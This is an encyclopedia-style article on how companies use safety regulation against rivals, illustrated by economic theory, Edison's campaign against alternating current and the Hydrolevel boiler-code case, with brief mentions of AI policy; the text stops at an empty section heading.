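# Industry influence on safety regulation and the use of safety fears against commercial rivals

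## How a safety rule can help one competitor against another

Governments use safety regulation, which includes laws, licences and technical standards, to protect people from dangerous products such as drugs, electrical wiring and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that make these products have long tried to shape the rules. Mostly they try to weaken them, because rules cost money, but some companies ask for stricter ones. The economist Steven Puller recounts in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006) that the American appliance maker Whirlpool spent heavily on designing more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency standards. A vice-president of Maytag, a competitor, complained that Whirlpool thought "government regulations can be used to their competitive advantage". Since 2023 several leading AI developers have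 called for rules on their own products and have faced the same complaint.

Bruce Yandle, another American economist, encountered the puzzle in 1976, when he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He had a long list of rules that cost a great deal and achieved little, and he found that many of the regulators he had expected to teach economics already understood it. He was more surprised that company representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of them. By his own account, he returned to his university very confused.

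### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Later writers called this idea regulatory capture, meaning that regulation serves a private interest over the public's because that interest influenced the people who made or applied it. Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. The rules must repeatedly or consistently be directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry's own intent and action must be the cause, so a rule that just happens to suit a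 big company does not qualify.

Stigler asked why an industry with political power would seek rules instead of cash, and answered that cash would attract newcomers who would take a share. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, except that existing refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery. A rule that keeps newcomers out lets existing firms keep the gains to themselves. He therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He also expected it to try to hinder substitutes for its product.

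Stigler's best example of the second tactic is the limits American states put on the size and weight of trucks, which resembled road-safety rules. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and therefore competed with the train. Heavy trucks do damage roads, but that cannot explain the difference. Across the 48 states, Stigler also found looser weight limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, so trucks threatened the railways less.

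The statistical evidence is weaker than the evidence from Texas. Carrigan and Coglianese cite Carpenter's objection that legislators who cared only about the public might have produced the same pattern, because thinly populated states would have long rail hauls and would also run less risk in allowing heavy trucks on their emptier roads. They also think Stigler's "as a rule" claimed too much. Within a decade of his article, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted many environmental and consumer rules that industry had fought.

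Stigler also offered an explanation of how an industry gets such a rule past the voters who pay for it. In Carrigan and Coglianese's summary, each voter has little reason to study the matter, while firms with a large stake give parties and candidates money and other help. Yandle added an account of how arguments about the public good can serve the same private interests. His illustration, from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), has become the best known in the field. Many American states once banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists lobbied openly for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut every legal bar and shop for a day. Yandle used the pair as a name for any coalition in which some people back a rule on principle and others because they profit from it. The Baptists supply the public argument, and the bootleggers,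 he added in a later essay, supply money to the politicians.

That essay, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), adds that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They wanted a ban on Sunday sales but would not have wanted a ban on Sunday drinking, which the Baptists might well have welcomed. The commercial interest in a safety rule is therefore usually found in details such as which technology it requires, whom it exempts and whether existing plants must comply. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, has applied the theory to AI, casting advocates of AI safety as the Baptists.

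### Raising rivals' costs

Yandle's bootleggers escape the Sunday law altogether, but a company that asks for regulation usually has to obey the rule itself. The rule helps the company only if the cost to its competitors outweighs its own. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman worked out when this happens. They started from predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells below cost until a smaller one fails. The large firm loses money on far more sales than its victim does, and has to hope that it can recover the losses later. Raising a rival's costs avoids these problems, because the rival cuts its output at once, the price can rise at once, and the rival need not even close. Government can impose such costs, and Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the leading firm practically nothing.

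The condition for the leading firm to gain is short. A firm's profit equals its output multiplied by the gap between the price and its average cost, that is, its total cost divided by the number of units it sells. Suppose the firm goes on selling exactly as much as before. Then its profit rises if

Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in the market price that the rule causes and ΔAC is the rise in the firm's own average cost. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied this to regulation directly. They wrote *r* for the strictness of the rule, *a* for the firm's output and *A*₂ for the amount that a small tightening adds to its total cost. The firm gains from the tightening if dp/dr > *A*₂/*a*, which is the same statement for a small change.

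The firm can usually do even better by adjusting its output afterwards, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Scheffman and Higgins point out in *20 Years of Raising Rivals’ Costs*. A rule that fails the test at the old level of output may still be profitable at another.

How far the price rises depends on the competitors and the customers. In the 1984 model, a dominant firm can gain only if the rule adds more to its rivals' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, than to its own average cost. If customers would stop buying at any higher price, the price cannot rise and nobody gains. A flat annual fee, the same for every firm, does not raise marginal cost, but it still affects which firms stay in business, because it raises average cost and a firm enters or stays in a market only if the price covers that cost.

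In the early 1990s, American courts and agencies closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser said it had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to comply. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's quarterly earnings rose 81%, to $86.6 million, according to a 1992 *Wall Street Journal* report that Yandle quotes. The price had risen by far more than Weyerhaeuser's costs. The company therefore benefited from the rule, but this doesn't show that it brought the rule about.

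### A worked example

In a hypothetical market, two firms sell the same product at the same price. The leader has revenue of $10 billion a year, while its rival has revenue of $100 million and a profit of $15 million. A new safety rule requires tests, records and outside audits that cost each firm $20 million a year, regardless of its size.

The rule turns the rival's profit into a loss of $5 million, so the rival closes. The leader pays the same $20 million, which is 0.2% of its revenue. Suppose all the rival's customers switch to the leader, which keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of making the goods. The leader gains $40 million from the new customers, or $20 million after paying for the rule. If only half of them switch, the gain is $20 million and the leader breaks even. If fewer switch, it would have been better off without the rule.

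In this version the leader gains customers and keeps its price the same. Under the Salop–Scheffman condition, the leader gains through price if the price rises by more than its own average cost. On a product that sells for $100, the rule adds 20 cents to the leader's average cost and would have added $20 to the rival's. With the rival gone and the leader selling no more than before, supply falls by about 1%. If each 1% increase in price reduces demand by 1%, the price rises by about a dollar, which is more than the 20 cents the rule adds to the leader's cost. If customers are five times as sensitive to price, it rises by only about 20 cents and the advantage disappears.

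The leader may not get such a rule, because the rival will fight it. Salop and his colleagues modelled the fight as an auction in which each side will spend up to what it stands to win or lose, and politicians respond to the higher bid. The model leaves out consumers because it assumes they are too scattered to organise. Here the rival would spend up to $15 million a year, its entire profit, and the leader can outbid it only if the leader expects to win more than seven-eighths of the rival's customers. A company that has not yet entered the market has invested nothing in it and has little to defend, so in the model it bids little or nothing. Excluding that company protects the leader just as well, which is why Salop and his colleagues called newcomers the "better buy".

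If the rule exempts every firm with revenue below $500 million, the rival pays nothing and keeps its profit and customers, while the leader still pays $20 million and gets nothing in return. This cut-off is a compliance threshold, the size, revenue or computing power above which a rule applies. The American AI bills of 2024–2026 contain many of them. If the leader supports the rule in this form, it cannot be doing so to harm its small competitors. It may believe in the rule, want the reputation, or fear a harsher law. It may also want to harm a larger competitor, such as a struggling firm with revenue of $600 million, which would not be exempt.

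Exemptions of this kind are common enough that Stigler built them into his theory, arguing that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. But many useful rules burden small firms most. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American law requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, and large companies can bear that cost far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, meant to make banks safer, led many small banks to leave the business.

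### Two aims and three channels

A company may want a safety rule to burden a rival, or it may want to avoid the burden itself through a weaker rule, a later date, an exemption or no rule at all. Moss and Carpenter call the second kind of influence "corrosive capture" and judge that it is now probably far more common than attempts to build barriers against newcomers. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 AI policy specialists, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

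A grandfather clause lets a company pursue both aims at once. It holds new plants to a strict standard but exempts old ones, which spares incumbents, the firms already in the market, and burdens later entrants. A firm may also change sides as its technology changes. In Puller's model, companies decide how much to spend on cleaner technology knowing that the regulator will tighten the standard if they succeed. This gives them a reason to delay, as analysts have accused American carmakers of doing over emission limits in the 1970s. But a company that expects to comply more cheaply than its competitors has a reason to develop the technology quickly and then ask for the tighter standard, as Whirlpool did.

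Companies reach the people who write the rules through three main channels. The most familiar is lobbying, which includes meetings, draft clauses, campaign money and testimony. Much of it happens before any bill exists. Interviewees named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up, as a channel for industry in 15 of the 17 AI interviews, and advocacy in 13.

A company can also demonstrate a danger by staging an experiment or publishing test results that frighten the public or persuade officials, as Thomas Edison's allies did with alternating current in 1888. Such a demonstration is most effective when outsiders cannot easily repeat it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, lists rapid innovation, officials who know less than the companies, and concentrated resources as the conditions that make an industry prone to regulatory capture, and finds all of them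 in AI.

The third channel, standard-setting, is the least visible. Standards bodies are usually private organisations whose committees write technical rules that lawmakers and buyers rely on. Many committee members come from companies, since companies employ the people who understand the subject. A few words in a standard about permitted materials or test methods can shut a competitor out of a market. Stigler mentions American building unions that used building codes to resist labour-saving materials.

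### Motive and merit

A danger can be real even when a company uses it to hurt its rivals. DuPont, a leading developer of substitutes for CFCs, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, planned to stop making CFCs ahead of schedule. Puller reports that some analysts thought the company hoped to speed up regulation and hurt competitors that had no substitute to sell. Even if they were right, CFCs were destroying the ozone layer and needed to be eliminated. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz say that regulation in general can raise both consumer welfare and the profits of one group of producers. Carrigan and Coglianese criticize Stigler for assuming that the two conflict without showing it. In Puller's model, the wish to hurt competitors can even benefit the public by leading companies to develop more clean technology than they otherwise would.

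A selfish motive is still a reason to check the evidence. If a company would announce a danger whether or not it existed, because it profits either way, the announcement is not evidence of the danger, and the public has to rely on data that others can examine. A warning that costs the company sales is more credible. Claims from a competitor that would have to pay for the rule need the same scrutiny, because it has its own reason to call the danger imaginary and the rule a case of regulatory capture. In the auction model, it will spend up to its whole expected loss on making that argument.

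A group's motive also tends to be easier to see in the remedy it supports than in the hazard it warns about. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, coal smoke from power stations was a real hazard, but the remedy was flawed. The law required costly scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from the smoke, in every new coal-fired plant, even those that burned low-sulphur coal. Miners of low-sulphur coal in the western states lost the advantage of selling a cleaner fuel. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states celebrated, and so did most environmental groups. Yandle nominated the law for the bootlegger-and-Baptist award of the decade.

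Harming a competitor does not necessarily harm the public. In *Exclusion and Antitrust* (1987), Krattenmaker and Salop proposed that courts ask first whether the conduct raised rivals' costs, and then whether it gave the firm power to raise prices. If enough other competitors remain, customers lose nothing. An attempt to shut out rivals may also fail. Around 1980, David Scheffman worked on a federal case that accused the largest American oil companies of squeezing independent petrol sellers. In their documents, the companies repeatedly worried about the independents and hinted at shutting them out. But sales figures showed that the independents were growing, in large part by selling fuel they bought from the big companies.

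Four questions apply to any company that presses for a safety rule or warns of a danger, whether it sells electricity, cigarettes or AI models. What did it claim, and on what evidence? Who stood to gain, given the details of the rule and the costs on each side? Did independent evidence show that the danger was real? Did the rule pass, did the competitor suffer, and was the public safer?

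## Edison's allies and the campaign against alternating current, 1888–1890

Thomas Edison opened his New York electricity business in 1882. It supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at about 110 volts. Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. At such a low voltage, the system needed thick copper wires, and a station could serve customers only within about a mile. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, which allows a transformer to raise or lower its voltage. George Westinghouse's company entered the market in 1886 with a system that sent alternating current through thin wires at about 1,000 volts and reduced the voltage before it reached customers' lamps, so one station could cover a whole town. Edison's disadvantage grew in 1887, when a French syndicate drove up the price of copper. In December 1888 Westinghouse boasted of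 orders for 48,000 lamps in October alone, compared with 44,000 a year for the Edison company (Hughes, 1958, *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*).

### Brown's letter

On 5 June 1888, the *New York Evening Post* printed a long letter from Harold P. Brown, a little-known electrical engineer who then had no visible tie to Edison. Brown began with three recent deaths in Manhattan, including those of a boy named Streiffer, who had touched a straggling telegraph wire, and a Mr. Witte. He described lighting circuits whose insulation had worn off or hung in shreds. He called alternating current "damnable" and wrote that companies used it only to save money on copper. He ended by proposing a set of rules, most of which concerned arc lamps, the glaring street lights that ran at high voltage. These rules would have required better insulation, automatic cut-offs and no more than about fifty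 lamps to a circuit. The last rule would have banned alternating current above 300 volts.

The deaths Brown cited did not support his proposed rule restricting alternating current, because he named nobody whom it had killed. He blamed Streiffer's and Witte's deaths on overloaded arc-light circuits, which he said carried a "pulsating" current that surged but did not reverse. He opposed banning pulsating current and thought simple precautions would make it fairly safe.

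A 300-volt limit would have removed the main reason for using alternating current. To deliver the same power at 300 volts instead of 1,000, a line must carry 3.3 times as much current, and the energy it loses as heat grows with the square of the current. Keeping losses the same would therefore take about eleven times as much copper. Edison's lighting system already ran below the limit, so the rule would have raised only his rivals' costs. In a December 1888 publication that he sent out as a circular, Brown put the expense at "about twice as much additional wire" and called it insignificant. That much wire would have tripled the copper, but the lines would still have lost more than three times as much energy as they did at 1,000 volts.

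Defenders of alternating current wrote to the New York Board of Electrical Control, which oversaw the city's wires, to attack Brown's competence and consistency. Hughes notes that Brown held patents for running household-type lamps and arc lamps on the same high-voltage circuit. Brown answered that he had withdrawn his device from sale in 1883 and meant it for streets and businesses, where owners could guard against the high voltage.

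### The dog at Columbia College

Brown now needed evidence. According to his circular, he called on Edison, whom he had never met, to borrow instruments, and Edison surprised him by offering his private laboratory in New Jersey. Edison also lent him an assistant, Arthur Kennelly, who later testified that Edison often let near-strangers work there. But *The Cruel Animal Testing Behind Thomas Edison's Quest* (Kean, 2021) reports two unusual conditions, that Brown keep quiet about the experiments and that he do them at night so people wouldn't hear the dogs howl. Edison explained in a letter to Henry Bergh, Jr, of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, that he wanted to learn how much electricity kills a dog and how to protect people who worked in electric lighting.

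On 30 July 1888 Brown presented his case to an invited audience at Columbia College in New York. Invention & Technology's *Inventing Electrocution* reports that he declared he represented no company or commercial interest. He then put a 76-pound Newfoundland cross in a cage, attached wires to its legs, and shocked it with direct current at rising voltages. At 1,000 volts the dog was in agony but alive. Brown promised to "make him feel better" and killed it with alternating current at 330 volts. Someone in the audience objected that the earlier shocks had weakened the dog. Brown sent for another dog to kill with alternating current alone, but an officer of the local animal-protection society stopped him.

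Brown wanted to prove that alternating current is deadlier than direct current at the same voltage, but he could not do so by giving a single dog direct current and then alternating current. The direct-current shocks may have injured the dog, as the objector suspected, and may also have made the final shock stronger. Three weeks later, Kennelly reported in a letter to the *New York World* that a strong current lowers a dog's electrical resistance. At lower resistance, the same voltage drives more current through the body. The shocks also differed in length. A relay cut off the direct current almost at once, but Brown used no relay for the alternating current, and Kennelly had found that longer shocks were deadlier. A fair test would have given each current to fresh dogs of similar size for the same length of time.

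Dr. P. H. Van der Weyde attacked the experiments in a paper he read to the National Electric Light Association, a trade body. Kennelly disputed the paper over several pages in a letter to the *Electrical Review*, but began by conceding that Van der Weyde's point about what could be deduced from the Columbia dog was "undeniable". In a letter to Frank Seymour Hastings, the secretary and treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company, Kennelly mocked Van der Weyde for wrongly calculating that Brown must have used about 82,000 volts. The association then resolved unanimously that neither alternating nor direct current was dangerous. This was plainly false, but it served the interests of the association's members, just as Brown's claims served Edison's.

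On 3 August Brown killed three more dogs at Columbia with alternating current alone. The New York Sun's *Electric Death for Dogs* described the demonstration as painless. It answered the objection that earlier shocks from direct current had weakened the animal before alternating current killed it. But Brown gave none of these three dogs direct current, so he could not compare the effects of the two currents.

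Edison's laboratory had better evidence. In Kennelly's tests, direct current killed dogs within thirty seconds at 300 to 700 volts, and alternating current did so at 100 to 250. He judged alternating current two and a half to three times as deadly on average, but warned that dogs varied too much for an exact figure. He was right that alternating current is deadlier at equal voltages. The audience at Columbia saw only the Newfoundland, which survived direct current, but Kennelly had also seen direct current kill at a lower voltage. His technical note of 9 July 1888 recorded that 800 volts applied for about two seconds killed a small mongrel. His note of 6 July recorded that a fox terrier died after several contacts at 1,400 volts.

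### Calves, a horse and the electric chair

The day before Brown's letter appeared, the governor of New York signed a law replacing hanging with electricity, as a state commission had recommended. In a letter of December 1887, Edison had advised the commission to use "alternating machines" and named Westinghouse as their main American maker. The law did not specify a type of current, and the legislature asked the Medico-Legal Society of New York how to carry it out. The society chose Frederick Peterson, the doctor who had assisted Brown at Columbia, to form a committee.

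Critics had also complained that dogs are smaller than people, so on 5 December 1888 Brown tested larger animals in Edison's laboratory while Edison, Peterson and the head of the state commission watched. Kennelly and Brown recorded several failures in a technical note dated 6 December. The first calf, which weighed 124½ pounds, received current through a transformer whose output dropped from 1,100 volts to 100. The calf fell and got up nine minutes later. Brown then applied 770 volts for eight seconds and wrote that death was instantaneous, although Kennelly and Peterson recorded in their own technical note that breathing took a minute and a half to stop. A second calf died after a five-second shock. A 1,230-pound horse survived three shocks, one of them 15 seconds long, with no apparent injury before a fourth, lasting 25 seconds, killed it.

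Brown used no direct current that day either. He showed that alternating current could kill an animal as heavy as a man at a lower voltage than the street lines carried, but he had clipped the calves' hair and pressed wet sponges to their skin. The horse's survival showed that the effect depended heavily on where and how the current entered the body. A week later the Medico-Legal Society recommended alternating current for executions.

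Westinghouse replied in the newspapers on 13 December 1888 that Brown was acting "in the interest and pay of the Edison Electric Light Company". He added that the tests showed no danger to ordinary citizens. In a letter to the *New York Times* of 18 December, Brown denied that he had ever been employed by Edison or any Edison company. He also challenged Westinghouse to a duel in which Westinghouse would take alternating current through his body while Brown took direct current, starting at 100 volts and rising by 50 at a time until one of them gave up. Westinghouse did not accept.

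In March 1889 the New York prison authorities authorised Brown to buy generators for the executions, and he obtained three second-hand Westinghouse machines. In a May 1889 letter to Edison, Brown said the state's purchase was a result of his own work. Newspapers identified the machines as Westinghouse's, as in an April 1890 report preserved by Georgia Historic Newspapers. On 6 August 1890 William Kemmler, a murderer from Buffalo, became the first prisoner executed by electricity. He was still breathing after the first application of current, and the executioners had to turn it on again. One newspaper called the execution a disgrace to civilization, in a report reprinted by Tesla Universe.

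### The letters in the *Sun*

On 25 August 1889, while Kemmler's appeal was before the courts, the *New York Sun* printed 45 letters from Brown's desk and accused him in an editorial of being the agent of a conspiracy against Westinghouse. Brown offered a $500 reward for the conviction of whoever had stolen his papers and noted that the *Sun* had published some of them, which Hughes takes as support for the letters' authenticity. Edison's files provide further support, as they contain Brown's letter to Edison of 17 March 1889, which closely matches the *Sun*'s text, although the surviving transcriptions differ on one voltage figure. They also contain the laboratory's copy of Kennelly's letter to Brown of 29 June 1889.

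The evidence against the company is strong. In a letter of 19 February 1889, Hastings sent Brown a list of Missouri state officials and suggested that each of them should get a pamphlet. Letters that the *Sun* never had add to this evidence. The day after the second Columbia demonstration, Brown wrote to Kennelly that it was "just as well that there should have been no Edison man there" and asked him to send Hastings the bill for a voltmeter that they were giving to the college.

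A month later Hastings sent Kennelly a cutting of his figures on killing voltages, including the 3,000 volts he had suggested for executions. That figure was awkward for a campaign that called 1,000 volts deadly. Kennelly replied that nobody knew what would certainly kill a man and that altering the statement would hardly be in good taste, though he offered to say more if it would help. The company also lobbied in its own name. Its president, Edward Hibberd Johnson, warned a senator by letter about alternating current in the US Senate, according to a later letter from Painter to Johnson.

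None of these letters shows that Brown drew a salary, so his denial may have been literally true. He had also been open about using Edison's laboratory, but he kept Hastings's part in the campaign from the public. After the exposure, he defended his work by comparing it to exposing a grocer who sells poison as sugar.

There is less evidence about Edison himself. By 1888 he was a consultant to the lighting companies and spent most of his time on other research. When Hastings arranged the December tests, he wrote to Kennelly because he did not want to trouble Edison. But Edison personally helped the campaign. In March 1889 Brown was pressing for a limit on alternating current in Scranton, Pennsylvania. He asked Edison for a few lines to show the mayor, and Edison sent a signed testimonial. In June Kennelly advised Brown how to answer the claim that electrocution was cruel, and wrote that he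 did so "at Mr Edison's instance".

The purchase of the generators implicates Edison most. On 27 March 1889 Brown asked him to approve $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for the prisons and to run a public efficiency test on one of them. Brown said this would help him get the Board of Health to shut off the overhead alternating-current circuits and would "head off investors" from Westinghouse. The managers of Edison's company would not act without his approval. "A word from you will carry it through", Brown wrote. On 13 May Brown told Edison that he had supplied the machines "thanks to your note to Mr. Johnson". Edison therefore knew the plan's commercial purpose and helped carry it out. Later that month, according to the Elmira Gazette, Edison told a journalist that all the electrical suppliers had agreed not to sell generators for executions.

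The plan had little to do with public safety. Another manufacturer, Thomson-Houston, obtained the second-hand machines for Brown. It sold alternating-current equipment itself and was probably already discussing a merger with the Edison company.

Edison seems to have believed that alternating current was dangerous and to have used that danger against a competitor. The letters do not show that he thought the danger imaginary or that he had recruited Brown in June 1888. In November 1886, when Westinghouse was only starting to sell his system, Edison predicted in a private letter that it would kill a customer within six months. In an 1889 article that Tesla Universe reprints, he wrote that he had taken animal life in the belief that "the end justified the means".

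### Counting the dead

High-voltage wires did kill people. In a letter to Edison of October 22nd, 1889, Brown counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and thought he was missing almost half. He blamed the increase on alternating current. But his totals covered every kind of electric lighting in a fast-growing industry, and without the number of lamps or miles of wire they cannot show which current was more dangerous. He enclosed a list of 18 deaths, most of them recent, and attributed ten to alternating current. He named Westinghouse's system in only one of those ten.

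By 1890 Brown was publicly claiming 30 deaths from alternating current. Hughes reports that Westinghouse's agents investigated and found only one that it might have caused. Neither count is reliable. Brown relied on newspapers and correspondents, and his totals varied. In November 1889 he had put the number at 40 in a letter to Edison. The agents worked for the accused company, and their figure of one is hard to believe given ten named victims in a few months. Brown had also written to George Westinghouse Jr. in April 1889 that the company's electrician had publicly admitted knowing of at least three deaths. Westinghouse's comparison of risks was a stronger argument. He wrote that in one year street cars and gas lighting had killed 87 people, while accidental electrocution had killed five and alternating current had killed nobody at home.

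Better evidence of the danger came from Elihu Thomson, Thomson-Houston's leading inventor. A fault inside a transformer could send the full street voltage into a house, as Brown had warned in June 1888. Thomson advised his company against alternating current on safety grounds until he had found a protective device for the transformer, and the company started selling the system only after that, in 1887. The company lost sales by waiting, which makes his warning more credible than Brown's. His remedy also did not require a 300-volt limit. The historian Millard, in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, likewise concludes that alternating current had distinct safety disadvantages, although it could send power cheaply over long distances.

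### The voltage limits

After the second Columbia demonstration, Brown was certain that the New York legislature would pass a 300-volt limit that autumn, but neither the legislature nor the Board of Electrical Control adopted one. Brown's best chance came in October 1889, when John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, died in the wires above a Manhattan street at lunchtime. His body hung burning for most of an hour in front of thousands of people. A few days later, on Brown's complaint, experts from the city's Health Department tested nine alternating-current circuits. They found between 150 and 600 volts between the wires and the ground, even though the insulation had passed earlier tests, and Brown reported that the department recommended a limit of 260 volts. The readings did not show how much current would pass through a person touching the wire, which determines whether a shock kills.

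The city left voltages unrestricted and enforced an existing law that required companies to put their lines underground. In December 1889, after a court upheld the law, workers cut down the overhead lines, and many streets stayed dark that winter. Burying the lines protected people in the street and let the companies keep their high voltages. Brown had argued in his first letter that burying alternating-current wires would only increase the danger inside houses.

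In February 1890 the Virginia legislature considered a similar bill to limit voltage. According to Hughes, its opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen cities and towns in the state that used electricity bought from the Edison system. The bill failed, as did a similar one in Ohio. A voltage limit might have passed in 1886, when Westinghouse had few customers who would have opposed it. By 1890 it threatened lighting systems that towns had already paid for, and those towns had representatives in the legislature. The Edison company was also losing its reason to want a limit. One of its manufacturing businesses began developing alternating-current equipment in October 1890, and in 1892 the company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which sold alternating-current systems in competition with Westinghouse.

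## Competitors writing safety codes: the Hydrolevel and Allied Tube cases

Edison's allies asked legislatures for a voltage limit and never got one. A company can sometimes get a similar rule through a standards body whose code governments adopt as law, without persuading any elected official. Some of the volunteers who write and interpret these codes work for competitors of the companies whose products they judge. Two newcomers, one selling a boiler control and the other plastic tubing for electrical wires, sued over such judgments. The US Supreme Court ruled in favour of both, in 1982 and 1988.

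### How a private code gains force

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a voluntary body whose members include firefighters, insurers, manufacturers and officials. It publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years, but cannot enforce it. The Supreme Court described the code's influence in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Many state and local governments adopt the code into law with little or no change. Private testing laboratories normally refuse to certify electrical products that do not meet it, and many insurers will not cover buildings that depart from it. Many inspectors, contractors and distributors also avoid products that fall outside it. A manufacturer whose product is left out of the code therefore loses sales even where the product is legal.

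In *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), the federal appeals court in New York cited a June 1982 survey on adoption of the code. Of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 26 had adopted it unchanged. Another 19 had amended it, but on average they changed only 12 of its 114 articles.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had similar influence over boilers. It had more than 90,000 members and published over 400 codes and standards. By the time of the Hydrolevel case, 46 states and all but one of Canada's provinces had adopted its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. European committees are now writing technical standards for AI that will also carry legal weight.

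### A question about boilers

If the water in a heating boiler runs too low, the boiler can overheat or explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel before the water reaches a dangerous level. For decades McDonnell & Miller dominated the market with a float that sank with the water and tripped a switch. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel entered the market with a fixed probe that cut off the fuel when the water dropped below it. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so its surface can dip below the probe for a moment while the overall level is still safe. Hydrolevel added a short time delay to keep these dips from shutting down the boiler.

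In early 1971 the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the rules for heating boilers. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and agreed to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code. James and Hardin helped to draft the question so that the answer would be no. Hardin was an executive at an insurance company controlled by the conglomerate ITT, which bought McDonnell & Miller within the year.

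Another McDonnell & Miller vice-president sent the letter under his own name. Bradford Hoyt, an ASME employee, passed it to Hardin, as was routine. Hardin could answer without consulting the rest of the subcommittee if he treated the reply as "unofficial". He wrote that the cutoff had to operate "immediately and positively" when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the tube that shows the water level. With a time delay, he added, there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall dangerously low. Hoyt signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery on 29 April 1971.

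The appeals court pointed out that Hardin's conclusion did not follow from the rule. A manufacturer can allow for the delay by placing the probe higher. If the water falls at half an inch a minute and the delay lasts 30 seconds, the water drops a quarter of an inch before the fuel stops, so the probe needs to sit at least that far above the limit. Low water was a real hazard, and a delay could be dangerous if the probe was too low. But Hardin's answer cast doubt on every cutoff with a delay, including those with a properly placed probe.

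McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME's boiler committee replied that the code did not prohibit time delays. But the committee also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning, suggested by James, that the fuel must be cut off before the water drops out of sight in the gauge glass. The warning was correct, but customers remained wary of Hydrolevel's product.

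ASME investigated after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974. It concluded that its officials had acted properly, without discovering that James had helped to write the question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The best evidence of McDonnell & Miller's motive is a November 1973 memo in which one of its executives recommended keeping James. The executive praised James's skill in getting the bodies that write codes to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", called this a planned strategy, and credited it for the company's market share of more than 70%. The executive may have exaggerated James's importance, since the company had led the market for decades, but the memo makes it hard to see the 1971 inquiry as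 an innocent request for advice.

### Why the engineering society was liable

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The trial court entered a $7.5 million judgment against it, but the appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered them recalculated.

ASME, a nonprofit organisation that sold no boiler controls, argued that it should not pay for a scheme it had neither approved nor benefited from. Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented with two colleagues, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. He thought it unfair that one fraudulent answer could ruin the whole organisation while the companies behind that answer paid far less, and he feared that ASME would stop answering questions.

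Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, relied on apparent authority, the rule that an organisation is responsible for what its agents do when outsiders reasonably believe they are acting for it. Customers trusted the letter because of ASME's reputation for expertise in boiler safety. Blackmun reasoned that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its committees did. If it were liable only when its agents meant to benefit ASME, it would escape responsibility for committee members who used its name to help their employers.

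After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began publishing its written answers to technical questions. Reviewing the answers for publication exposed a few technical errors, which ASME corrected. ASME had thus already found a way to protect itself when Powell argued that a voluntary association had no adequate one. In 2004 Congress reduced the financial risk to standards bodies with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. Bodies that notify the federal antitrust authorities of their work are now liable only for actual damages arising from it, instead of the triple damages usual in antitrust cases. The act does not extend this protection to the companies that take part in the work.

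### Packing a meeting in Boston

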